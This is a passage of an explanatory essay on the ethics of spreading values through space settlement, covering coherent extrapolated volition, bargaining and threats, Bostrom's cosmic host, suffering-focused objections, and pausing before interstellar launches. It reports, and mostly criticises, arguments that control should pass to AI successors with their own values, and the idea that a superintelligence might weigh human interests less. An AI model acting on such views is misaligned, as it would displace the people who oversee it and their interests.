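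People already agree that many things are good, such as health and wealth, but those help with almost any aim. The agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue their final aims directly. A life designed for as much pleasure as possible might become unbroken bliss with hardly any desires left, which would be worth little to someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want. Forethought compares this to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

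Moral progress so far is weak evidence too. People who lacked equal standing often won it by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and digital workers designed to enjoy servitude would not. This matters for any attempt to spread equality, because a colony could be full of such workers and none of them would complain.

The essay's central argument concerns whether there are moral facts. If there are, they would probably seem strange to most people, who might learn them without caring or avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing leads different people to the same answer. Even two people who both wanted as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The chance of full agreement falls quickly as such questions multiply. Two people with a 90 per cent chance of agreeing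 on each of 20 independent questions have only a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all of them.

Greater wealth may not lead people to do much more good. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion but give away around $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. People might give more once they have everything they want for themselves, since one more galaxy adds little to personal comfort, but some selfish desires have no limit. Forethought gives the examples of someone who collects galaxies and someone who always wants more shrines to their own image.

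This is a strong case against complete convergence, but CEV can work with much less agreement. People can agree to ban slavery or give every settler a vote without agreeing on the best possible experience. Partial agreement could be enough to spread equal standing, but people would probably still disagree about equal shares and priority to the worse off.

### Bargaining between different values

Where people still disagree, they can trade. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also sometimes share the same resources. If one group values bliss and another wisdom, they could create people who have both.

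Suppose the Owners would be completely satisfied with the nearest 5 per cent of the galaxies. They could then trade the rest of their share for those galaxies. If the Sharers and Wardens split the gain evenly, the Sharers would run 55 per cent of the galaxies and the Wardens would keep 40 per cent wild. The value to the Sharers would rise from 47 to 56, and to the Wardens from 33 to 51.

This trade is possible because the Owners want a limited amount. If every group always wanted more galaxies and did not care which ones, no group would have anything to offer another. Groups with similar values can also find it hard to trade. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

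Some egalitarians object to inequality wherever it occurs, which weakens their bargaining position. If the Sharers counted free ownership as −100 instead of 20, the original division would be worth only 5 to them. The trade would raise this to 50, so they would have much more reason to bargain, and the Owners could demand more in return.

Forethought thinks that if only a narrow range of futures would be very good, the most likely way to reach one is through partial convergence combined with trade. It warns that this could fail if a few people held all the power, or if a majority banned things that only a minority valued. Giving everyone equal weight at the start would help with the first risk but not the second.

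### Threats

Bargaining also rewards people who can make things worse for others. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he is worse off than if she had never existed. Kind people might lose most of what they have this way, since they are less willing to make threats themselves.

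A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital's account in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, shows how few people it would take. Suppose a negotiation starts from the rule that, if it fails, a randomly chosen person will rule the universe. One person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good ruler's universe would be good. If an empty universe counts as zero, the expected value of failure for everyone else is

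0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

The other 99 per cent would rather have an empty universe than risk hell, so the one per cent could demand every galaxy in return for not creating it. Yudkowsky accepted this as enough reason never to start from a random ruler.

A ban on torture that took effect before any bargaining would remove the threat. CEV might include such a ban, because 99 per cent of people would strongly agree on it. Forethought is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Distance makes threats harder to prevent. Like Earl in his deal with Andy, Bob could not check what Alice did in another galaxy without something like an enforcer there.

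### Whether the result depends on the path of reflection

A person's conclusions may depend on which arguments they hear first, whom they talk to and which AI advises them. One sceptic of CEV pointed out that to make a friend wiser, some people would send them to a rationality forum and others to church. An AI carrying out CEV would have to choose one of these approaches, or a mixture, before it could know what the wiser friend would want.

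In the 2026 discussion of AI 2040, a defender of CEV gave much the same answer as Yudkowsky. The AI would simulate a person's reflection many times along different paths, and act only on wishes that nearly all the simulations shared. If a settler favoured equal shares in half the simulations and opposed them in the other half, the AI would leave the question open.

This deals with chance differences between paths, but the designers must still choose which paths to simulate, how far reflection may move people from their first intuitions, and how much weight to give a simple theory over those intuitions. A bias in these choices would affect every simulation, like the shared fault in the five-copy example, so agreement among the simulations would not reveal it.

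Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another reasonable method if the first failed, up to three in total. He calculates that choosing among three methods gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Trying sixteen to find a result they liked would be gerrymandering. The limit restrains programmers who want a particular answer, but it doesn't correct assumptions they all share.

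### An idealised self that seems alien

Even if every path of reflection led to the same values, people might not want those values now. *time to think about asi constitutions* objects that CEV does not guarantee that we would now endorse the values it produced. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical thought, this person might conclude that the partner's interests deserve no more weight than a stranger's. Few people would change their plans today because they expected to reach that conclusion.

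But a future that horrifies us may still be good. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they could have vetoed that future, they would have prevented some of its best changes. As safeguards, he suggests giving less influence to wishes that would be hard to explain to us, and perhaps appointing a "Last Judge", one tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

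The defender in the AI 2040 discussion kept meeting people who would not identify with a version of themselves that had thought for a thousand years. The defender therefore suggested asking what that future self would do if it were trying to help the present one, perhaps after a long conversation between them. This would make the result less alien, but it would also protect more of our prejudices, since a slaveholder's wiser self might not free anyone if it were helping him on his own terms.

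Another participant proposed a one-sentence version, in which you receive a warning whenever you would certainly wish later that you had received one. This rule is much easier to accept because it leaves the decision to the person. It is also much weaker than CEV, since a ruler could ignore the warning.

### Present humans as the electorate

The list of people alive on one day is an odd basis for deciding the future of billions of galaxies. It leaves out the dead and the unborn, and includes animals and AI systems only to the extent that living people care about them. Yudkowsky replies that the process has to start somewhere and can extend membership later, for instance to chimpanzees. But those left out would depend on the goodwill of those already included, as women did when only men could vote on women's suffrage.

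If humans, aliens and AI systems would all reach the same view after good reflection, any reasonable list of whose views count gives the same answer. If even humans would disagree, the answer depends on the list. Forethought considers both cases more likely than one in which humans converge only with each other, because shared human nature seems too vague to settle every detail. In both of the likelier cases, humans are special only because they are the ones who have to agree to the plan.

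A fixed date does have one practical advantage, which is that nobody can gain influence by copying themselves. A fixed list of claimants to the galaxies has the same advantage.

CEV could also work out each person's wishes separately and give everyone a world of their own. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it would permanently fix the programmers' rules about who counts as an individual and how the worlds interact. A joint process can later decide to give everyone a separate world, but separate worlds could not reunite to rewrite the rules. He admits that if libertarians are right, even a temporary collective process wrongs people.

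### How neutral the procedure is

CEV gives everyone equal standing, treats individuals as the units that count, and assumes that more knowledge and argument improve a person's wishes, so it is not a neutral way to find out what people value. Someone who believes that scripture outranks human reflection, or that elders should speak for their families, has reason to object to all three.

Yudkowsky answers a more selfish objector, Dennis, who thinks fairness means that he should own the world. Dennis cannot state this as a general rule without naming himself, so nobody else has a reason to adopt it. That answer does not work against the believer, who can state a rule without names, such as "follow this book". The reply to the believer is that if the book is right, people who reflect well should come to see that. Someone who thinks faith must come before reflection would not accept this reply.

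The objection is therefore correct, but it also applies to every alternative, since any way of combining people's wishes has to give them some weight. CEV differs from programming in liberal values because its result can overrule the values it started from. Arbital defends this by asking whether people who favour liberal democracy would want to live with their first definition of it a million years later.

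For egalitarians, that openness is also a risk. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80 per cent of people would remain selfish after reflection and 20 per cent would care about fairness. The majority might take away the minority's say, or let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to put a bill of rights in the starting program. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he would also be deciding for everyone else. His remaining safeguard is the Last Judge, who can refuse to let the process begin. The Judge would have to refuse before any probes left, because a later order to stop might reach them only after they had settled a star and copied themselves.

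## Reasons not to spread human values as such

Extrapolating human wishes would still let human wishes determine how space is settled, and some writers doubt that they should. Older civilisations may already have rules that newcomers ought to follow, and AI settlers may be as entitled to their own values as grown children are. Settlement might also cause more suffering than good intentions could make up for.

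### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) argues that humanity should behave more like a guest in the universe than its owner. The "cosmic host" is the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

| Step | Main support | Status |
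|---|---|---|
| A cosmic host probably exists | A vast or infinite universe, the simulation argument, multiverse theories, religion | Conjecture, partly based on astronomy |
| The host cares about places it does not control | It may be benevolent, or have bargains to keep | Conjecture |
| Its members share some norms | Advanced societies may converge or learn to cooperate | Conjecture |
| We have reason to respect those norms | Comparison with guests and citizens | Moral argument |
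| A superintelligence could discover the norms better than we can | Its greater intelligence | Conjecture |

If every step holds, people should build AI that respects the host's norms, even where these differ from human ones. Bostrom hedges nearly every step, and the uncertainty compounds. If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right would be about 17 per cent.

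Astronomy supports the first step but makes the next ones harder to defend. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, but Bostrom thinks the part we can observe may well contain none. Most of the civilisations that astronomy gives us reason to expect are therefore too far away to ever reach us. A simulator could reach us, but that possibility depends on a separate argument.

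Bostrom answers that influence may not require contact. Suppose a civilisation beyond the edge of the reachable universe hates torture wherever it happens, and humans would like its subjects to be free. The civilisation frees some of its subjects if it predicts that civilisations like ours would ban torture. If we expect it to reason this way, we have a motive to ban torture, even though no signal ever passes between us. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a related idea. If distant agents make decisions much as we do, our choice to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too.

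The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that this works only to the extent that the agents think alike. It cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that human-like intelligence is a recent accident, not something evolution tends to produce. Advanced civilisations might also be dormant until the universe cools, hidden for fear of attack, or uninterested in anyone else. The host would then be only the minority that likes to interfere, and its wishes would not represent advanced life in general. The essay also distinguishes a norm, which several parties uphold because each expects the others to, from a rule that a much stronger party imposes with almost no effort. Fear of the stronger party is a reason to obey such a rule, but it doesn't give the rule moral authority.

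Bostrom supports the moral step of his argument with analogies. If several people sharing a sleeping compartment want the window open, even a fellow traveller strong enough to shut it has some reason to leave it open. Likewise, a guest should follow odd house rules, and an immigrant should obey laws that seem mildly harmful. Bostrom also asks why our species, with its troubled history, would judge moral questions better than the average member of the host, which surpasses us in nearly every other kind of knowledge.

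These comparisons support deferring to the host on small matters. They don't show that humans should accept slavery if the host permits it, since a decent guest would break a house rule that required beating the servants. Bostrom also considers a stronger possibility, that cosmic norms partly determine what is right or wrong. On that view slavery could be right, which most egalitarians would take as a reason to reject the view.

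An AI built on this argument would be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen. It would cooperate widely, use only a permitted share of its resources for its makers' purposes, and perhaps help to end other civilisations' conflicts. Bostrom suspects that the host would care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily those goals can be satisfied. Human goals are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. The goals of someone who objects to inequality in every galaxy, like the Sharers in the earlier bargaining example, are much harder to satisfy.

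Bostrom also thinks the host would probably want us to build superintelligence, and would dislike delays that might mean nobody ever builds it. A leading developer's voluntary six-month safety check would be fairly harmless, because it would end when competitors caught up, but a global six-month ban could become permanent. This conclusion bears directly on policy today, but it is among the least secure, because it rests on a guess about the host's wishes as well as all the earlier steps.

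*What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests a more cautious design, in which an AI gives cosmic norms a small weight at first and increases it if evidence for them appears. For now, such an AI would act almost entirely on human values.

The essay's idea has also been tested on current language models. Each model was given a constitution that put the probability that a cosmic host exists at either 10 or 90 per cent, and then faced 30 moral dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mostly chose to reduce suffering, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most willing to side with the host when the constitution treated the host's existence as likely. A follow-up, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, describes the work as exploratory and warns that the samples are small and the models may only be matching patterns. The results show that a constitution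 influences some models more than others, but they are not evidence of what a host would want.

### AI successors with their own values

*The future of AI*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton explains his reasoning in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that control will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people.

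Sutton also thinks people should feel good about this. Humans can create intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how the children's minds work. Designed minds could understand and improve their own successors. Sutton considers humanity's record poor and warns against feeling entitled to always get our way because we were here first. Attempts to dictate the future also cause conflict, since people want different futures. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton has cautioned against keeping AI agents in an inferior status, which is itself an appeal to equality.

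An essay in the magazine Mindplex applies this view to space. It uses the writer Hugo de Garis's terms "Terrans", who put humanity first, and "Cosmists", who care more about intelligence, life and complexity flourishing throughout the universe. The essay takes the Cosmist side and regards future conscious AIs as "mind children" who would settle the stars and leave the solar system to ordinary humans, though anyone who wished could join them as an upload. The essay compares fear of this future to a five-year-old's fear of growing up. The child's values and interests disappear, but the adult remembers the child fondly and doesn't regret the change.

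This case is strongest for distant colonies, because their AI inhabitants might live there for billions of years, while the people who launched the probes would never see the place. A founder who fixed the inhabitants' values in advance would be like a parent who chose a child's career, spouse and religion before birth.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but did not share his optimism. He said people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though Nazis were human too. Someone in Russia in the 1900s who wanted change could still have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Even if some succession is inevitable, its character may still be undecided, and Sutton agrees that it could turn out well or badly.

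Intelligence helps an AI get what it wants, and consciousness may give it a claim to decent treatment, but neither makes its goals good. A brilliant, fully conscious AI could enjoy tormenting weaker minds. People would owe it protection from cruelty, as they do a human prisoner, but they would have no duty to let it rule over others across a galaxy. The Cosmist goals of intelligence and complexity don't ensure a good outcome either, since even a string of random digits is maximally complex by one standard mathematical measure.

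It is also unclear what an AI's "own" values are, because its first values come from training whether or not anyone chooses them. GPT-4o's developers presumably never chose the unequal values that Mazeika and colleagues found it places on different lives. Makers who refuse to impose values leave an AI's values to chance, and a colony's inhabitants would be as bound by an accident of the training data as by a founder's decision.

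Patel proposed raising AI the way sensible parents raise children, with honesty and a refusal to do harm but no fixed plan for their lives. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on any values. Patel replied that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then suggested that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this very important. This suggestion narrows their disagreement a great deal, because an AI that respects consent already has a value that many humans would want to spread. In *Richard Sutton*, another interview with Sutton, the podcaster Daniel Faggella asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy.

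Sutton also observes that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, so succession would take little from them. An egalitarian could instead conclude that these people should have more say.

Humans and their successors could also divide the universe between them. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and reshaping everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. They start by asking whether people should let something better than humans in every morally relevant way replace them, if all humans would die. Their plan avoids this choice and requires little sacrifice from either side. If humanity kept the whole Milky Way, the successors would still get all but one of the roughly four billion galaxies that the fastest probes in the 2013 plan could reach.

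Baum and Owe admit that they cannot definitively refute someone who would reshape Earth too. Their plan settles where humans may live, but it leaves open what counts as moral value in the rest of the cosmos, and so whose values should spread. Nothing would keep the successors away from Earth unless they, or something able to stop them, respected the boundary, so the successors would have to keep at least that one human wish.

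### When settlement multiplies suffering

People who prioritise preventing suffering may object to settlement by anyone, however kind. Settlers who brought life to a barren planet might fill it with wild animals that starve, fall ill or get eaten. A colony could run billions of digital minds as cheap labour without asking whether they feel pain. A ruler who controlled the air supply could oppress a population that had nowhere else to go. Spreading imperfect values could make all of this happen in billions of places, so it might be better not to spread at all.

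In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) uses David Althaus's model to judge this. The model compares the expected ratio of happiness to suffering with how much more a unit of suffering matters than a unit of happiness. Readers can find their own weight by considering a utopia of kind, intelligent people that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and deciding how many happy people it would need before they were willing to create it. Someone who answers 10,000 treats one extreme sufferer as outweighing about 100 happy people.

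An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. A good settlement is worth 100 points of happiness. A bad one contains 100 points of suffering and no happiness, and each point of suffering counts w times as much as a point of happiness. If p is the chance that a settlement turns out badly, its expected value is

100 × [(1 − p) − p · w].

Staying home counts as zero.

| Chance of a bad settlement | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 | w = 1,000 |
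|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8 | 98.9 | 89.9 | −0.1 |
| 1% | 98 | 89 | −1 | −901 |
| 10% | 80 | −10 | −910 | −9,910 |
| Break-even chance | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.1% |

Two people could agree that one settlement in a hundred will go badly and still disagree about whether settlement is good overall. If a bad settlement is as bad as 10 good ones are good, settlement is nearly as good as if nothing ever went wrong, but if it is as bad as 1,000 good ones are good, settlement is a disaster. On some views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so any real chance of such suffering rules settlement out. The same follows if creating happy people adds no value but creating miserable ones is bad, since the good settlements then can't offset the bad ones.

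Nobody has a sound estimate of p. Gottlieb is fairly hopeful, because much suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else. People keep hens in cages to get cheap food, not to make them suffer. Meat grown without animals could give people the same taste without that suffering, and space colonies would have an incentive to develop it because livestock would be hard to raise there. This is a good reason to expect fewer farm animals in space, but it is less reassuring about digital workers, because a colony might not notice their suffering and the most efficient workers might be ones that suffer.

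Bad settlements may also be less terrible than the example assumes. Gottlieb discusses a scenario by Marko Kovic in which 10 billion people live on Earth roughly as they do now, 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems, and 500,000 on Mars are even sicker. If the people on Venus and Mars still have lives worth living, this future would be better, under most moral theories, than one in which they never existed. Egalitarians may hesitate because the settlers are much worse off than people on Earth, and may care whether Earth could have helped them and chose not to.

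Restraint is also hard to achieve. Suppose w is 10, and careful settlers create bad settlements 10 per cent of the time and careless ones 30 per cent. The careful group's settlements are then worth −10 each on average and the careless group's −230, so it would be best if nobody went. But if the careful group stays home and the careless group settles those stars instead, the result is much worse than if the careful group had gone. Staying home is the right policy only if nearly everyone does it, or if the places the careful group gives up stay empty.

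A reliable ban on torture could also change the conclusion. If an enforcer reduced the careful group's chance of a bad settlement from 10 per cent to 1, the value of each settlement would rise from −10 to 89. Gottlieb leans towards settlement but has little confidence in the assumptions behind this view. For anyone who gives suffering a high weight, these figures are a reason to send protection against extreme suffering before any wider set of values. Equality alone would not be enough, because everyone in a colony could be equally miserable.

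### Who counts as an equal

A colony that promises equality also has to decide who is included. Gottlieb would include any being that can be conscious, because only then can its life go well or badly for it. By that test, a hen counts and a microbe almost certainly doesn't. An AI counts if it can have experiences. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, discusses how people might judge whether an AI has moral status. In a summary of a paper with Carl Shulman, Bostrom says it is increasingly urgent to work out terms for living with such AIs.

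Some kinds of equality suit animals poorly. A hen cannot vote and has no use for an equal share of a star. It can benefit from equal consideration, which means a given amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it. Giving priority to the worse off would help the hen most, but it could use up the colony's whole budget. If insects can suffer and ten thousand settlers bring a billion of them, nearly all of the worst-off inhabitants will be insects.

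**Copied minds** are easier to protect than to give votes to. Torturing a thousand copies of one settler creates a thousand victims, even if the law gives the copies a single vote between them. A colony could therefore have them share one vote while still counting each copy as a separate victim under its ban on cruelty.

Digital minds may also differ greatly from people in how much they can enjoy. *What can we say about the cosmic host* refers to Shulman and Bostrom's idea of "super-beneficiaries", minds that could feel so much more, or think so much faster, that their interests would outweigh everyone else's in any total. Suppose nine humans and one such mind share 100 units of energy, and the mind gets a thousand times as much wellbeing from each unit. An equal split gives everyone 10 units, while maximizing total wellbeing gives the mind all 100. Giving priority to the worse off leaves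 the mind very little, because it needs almost no energy to live better than the humans.

**Future people** cannot speak for themselves, and the decision to settle affects which of them will exist. Although nobody who is never born can complain of missing a share, people born in a colony could complain that its founders fixed their laws for them. Equal standing between generations is therefore a reason to leave much of a colony's law open to change. It may also be a reason to fix a few protections, such as a ban on slavery, so that no generation can deny the next a say.

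Extraterrestrials might use quite different voting rules. Bostrom lists several, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of available energy, and extra votes for whoever came first. In a hypothetical dispute, 10 billion humans use the energy of one star, 90 billion small minds use the energy of four stars, and a single giant mind uses the energy of 95 stars.

| Share of the vote | Humans | Small minds | Giant mind |
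|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 10% | 90% | Almost none |
| One civilisation, one vote | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One joule, one vote | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Most human egalitarians would choose one vote per person. The giant mind could object that this treats it as no more important than one tiny mind, and Bostrom argues that we should not insist on the rule that seems fairest to us. But if humans accept one vote per joule because the host prefers it, they give up equal standing for a rule that lets those with the most energy decide.

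Including animals, AIs and aliens could extend the value of equality or replace it, depending on why people should be equal. If the reason is that each of them can suffer, leaving out hens or conscious machines was always inconsistent, and giving them equal consideration extends the old value, even if they don't get votes or equal shares. If the reason is that people can reason together and live under laws they make, many AIs and aliens qualify, but hens would need protection on other grounds.

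Gottlieb imagines the Korgs, aliens who are conscious but have no concept of themselves, and allows that humans might be justified in giving the Korgs' interests less weight than their own. A superintelligence could use the same reasoning to give human interests less weight, since humans may lack some mental ability that it considers essential.

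## Waiting before settling other stars

A machine that copies itself at another star carries its makers' values with it, and they may be unable to call it back. They can build it without first deciding who counts as an equal, or how much suffering a happy colony can make up for. Several philosophers therefore want humanity to examine its values before sending such machines. A pause could still allow telescopes and scientific probes that cannot copy themselves, but it would temporarily forbid launches that decide who gets which stars.

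### Why an early division of the stars could last

Waiting is worth the trouble only if a hasty division would be hard to undo. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that it would be. He is answering people who think the effects of everything except extinction will fade over millions of years.

History seems to support them, since almost no regime or creed has kept control for long. MacAskill replies that control could still become lasting, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. Like Finnveden and colleagues, on whom he relies for the technical case, he expects advanced AI to remove most of what has made regimes fall. He adds that lasting control would not require a world government, since two rival countries could sign a treaty and build all their police and military AI to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's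 systems well enough to be sure they would.

Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent in a similar way. If defenders have the advantage over attackers, whoever owns a star system at the start can keep it. Under "finders keepers", the groups that happened to be strongest when the probes left would stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a planned division would preserve the planners' mistakes. Owners could sell or give away stars later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

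Defence dominance is still a conjecture. A reader of MacAskill's short summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked what would happen if several undying institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until some wiped out the others, and the future would be no more fixed than the course of evolution. MacAskill's argument requires either one dominant power or defences good enough to make such fighting pointless. If attackers have the advantage, an early division would probably not last, and the case for waiting would have to rest on the danger of war instead.

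MacAskill also thinks that brief control can grow into permanent control, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. A world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Whether this works depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first period. If it halves with each new period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10 per cent, the government has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, and will certainly fall eventually. Many rulers have tried to extend their hold on power, but their record is weak evidence of how fast the risk would fall for a regime run by AI.

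His overall estimate, which is a personal judgement, is that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Agreements that expire and rules with a trigger

In a companion essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill lists ways to keep humanity's options open. He warns that nobody has examined them in depth and that some may be harmful.

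MacAskill would have major new laws and institutions end after a set term unless people renew them. The idea goes back to Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Because AI could speed up events so much, a term could be measured in computation instead of years.

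A time limit works better for a ban than for a permission. If governments let a company settle a star for 20 years, they can end the permission, but the machines will still be there. When a ban expires, though, the race to settle reopens on a date everyone knows in advance, so racers can prepare during the ban. The agreement would have to specify what happens if its members fail to renew it.

MacAskill also suggests rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. Another possible trigger is the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments that think rapid expansion is many decades away have little reason to resist such rules.

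The 1 per cent trigger might leave little time, even though it sounds early. If space industry doubled every year while Earth's economy stood still, it would catch up in less than seven years, or less than seven months if it doubled every month. Accountants could also argue for years about whether the trigger had been reached, since many estimates of the space economy include satellite television. The power that machines collect away from Earth would be a better measure, because it tracks what the rule is meant to limit.

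Another option is to limit what anyone may take. Governments could ban ownership of more than a certain quantity of space resources, or require many countries to approve each claim. MacAskill would also add a clause to any new space law that allows travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. He thinks such a clause could be adopted without much resistance. Limits inside the solar system would greatly affect growth. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so leaving that energy unused would lower the ceiling on industrial expansion by about the same factor.

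MacAskill thinks governments will probably not choose to delay settling other stars. He also thinks it reasonably likely that whoever seizes resources in space first will keep them.

### The long reflection

The best-known version of the proposal is the long reflection. MacAskill introduced the idea, and Ord's *The precipice* made it the middle stage of a plan for humanity. People would first make themselves safe from extinction, then reflect on what is worth doing, and only then do it on a large scale. MacAskill describes the long reflection as a state with little existential risk or urgency, in which people have the freedom and ability to work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. He treats it as one possible "viatopia", his word for a halfway state from which a very good future is likely. Another possible viatopia is a grand bargain that splits the universe between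 value systems, which would not require agreement about ethics.

A long reflection, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, leaves the thinking to people, though probably with AI advisers. Some supporters imagine it taking centuries of public argument, while others hope that superintelligent philosophers would finish most of the work much sooner.

Robin Hanson has argued against the idea, partly because some authority would have to hold everyone else back. One self-copying probe could start settlement, so the authority would have to restrain every group capable of launching one. MacAskill's own work gives a reason to fear such an authority, since a world body that could renew its own mandate every 20 years might stay in power indefinitely. A few large states that monitored one another would be less dangerous, but would probably find it harder to maintain a pause for centuries.

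Critics can also say that people learn what they value by living in different ways, and that debate alone is a poor substitute. Requiring agreement before allowing new ways of life would prevent people from gaining most of this evidence. This objection is weaker against a pause that covers only other stars, because the solar system has room for many different societies. If one society tried equal shares and another tried equal standing for a century, people would have better evidence than theory alone.

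Staying on Earth does not guarantee reflection. MacAskill describes several ways values could become fixed there. Rulers could stop ageing and keep their posts. Parents and companies could design new minds that shared their opinions. Believers could make their faith unshakeable, as one commenter on Plan A predicted. A thousand years of this could leave people less open to argument than they are now. A pause on launches would therefore need some limits on these technologies too, which makes the objection about authority harder to answer.

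The pause might never end. If people go on disagreeing, anyone who prefers an empty galaxy can always ask for more time. A pause extended this way is also lock-in, though milder than most kinds, because later generations could still decide to settle other stars.

### What a delay would cost

Because the universe is expanding, the longer humanity waits, the less of it humanity can reach. Ord estimates the yearly loss at about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. The table applies these figures and sets them beside his estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a natural existential catastrophe.

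| Length of the pause | Galaxies lost | Share of what is reachable | Chance of a natural catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 300 | 1 in 50 million | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 | 1 in 5 million | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 30,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1% |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 0.02% | 63% |

Over the first few thousand years, the expected loss from natural disasters is about 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. The last column probably overstates the danger for a civilisation with advanced AI, which could deflect asteroids and spread across the solar system during the pause. It also leaves out wars and other man-made disasters, which could be far more likely. Either way, a disaster at home is a greater threat to a civilisation that waits than the loss of galaxies, which supports Ord's view that safety has to come before reflection.

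Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the chance of at least a hundred trillion human lives, but that number is enormous only because the total number of possible lives is enormous. Ord's figure of about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the reachable universe agrees fairly well with Bostrom's, though Bostrom also counts starlight that goes unused in the meantime.

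On these figures, a pause of 1,000 years would be worthwhile if it made the future better by more than one part in five million. But if the pause raised the chance of a permanent world tyranny by a tenth of a percentage point, and a future under that tyranny had no value, the expected harm would be 5,000 times the value of the lost galaxies. The harm from delay therefore depends much more on who runs the pause than on how many galaxies are lost.

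These calculations assume that a future with twice as many galaxies is twice as good. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may see no loss when a galaxy becomes unreachable. The pause may also matter very little to someone who cares mostly about people alive today, because one solar system could make them all rich.

### How one country or company could end the wait

A pause on leaving the solar system would not stop a race inside it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how the winner of that race could dominate everyone else without attacking them.

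Advanced AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, since output would buy more machines that do more work. The essay models this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else together has 40. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the others have grown only two and a half times, and its share is 86 per cent. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent.

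That result assumes no trade and no copying. If the leader started with less than half of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter today, although Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it past half. Lagging countries can also copy inventions, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing and thinks a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to overcome it.

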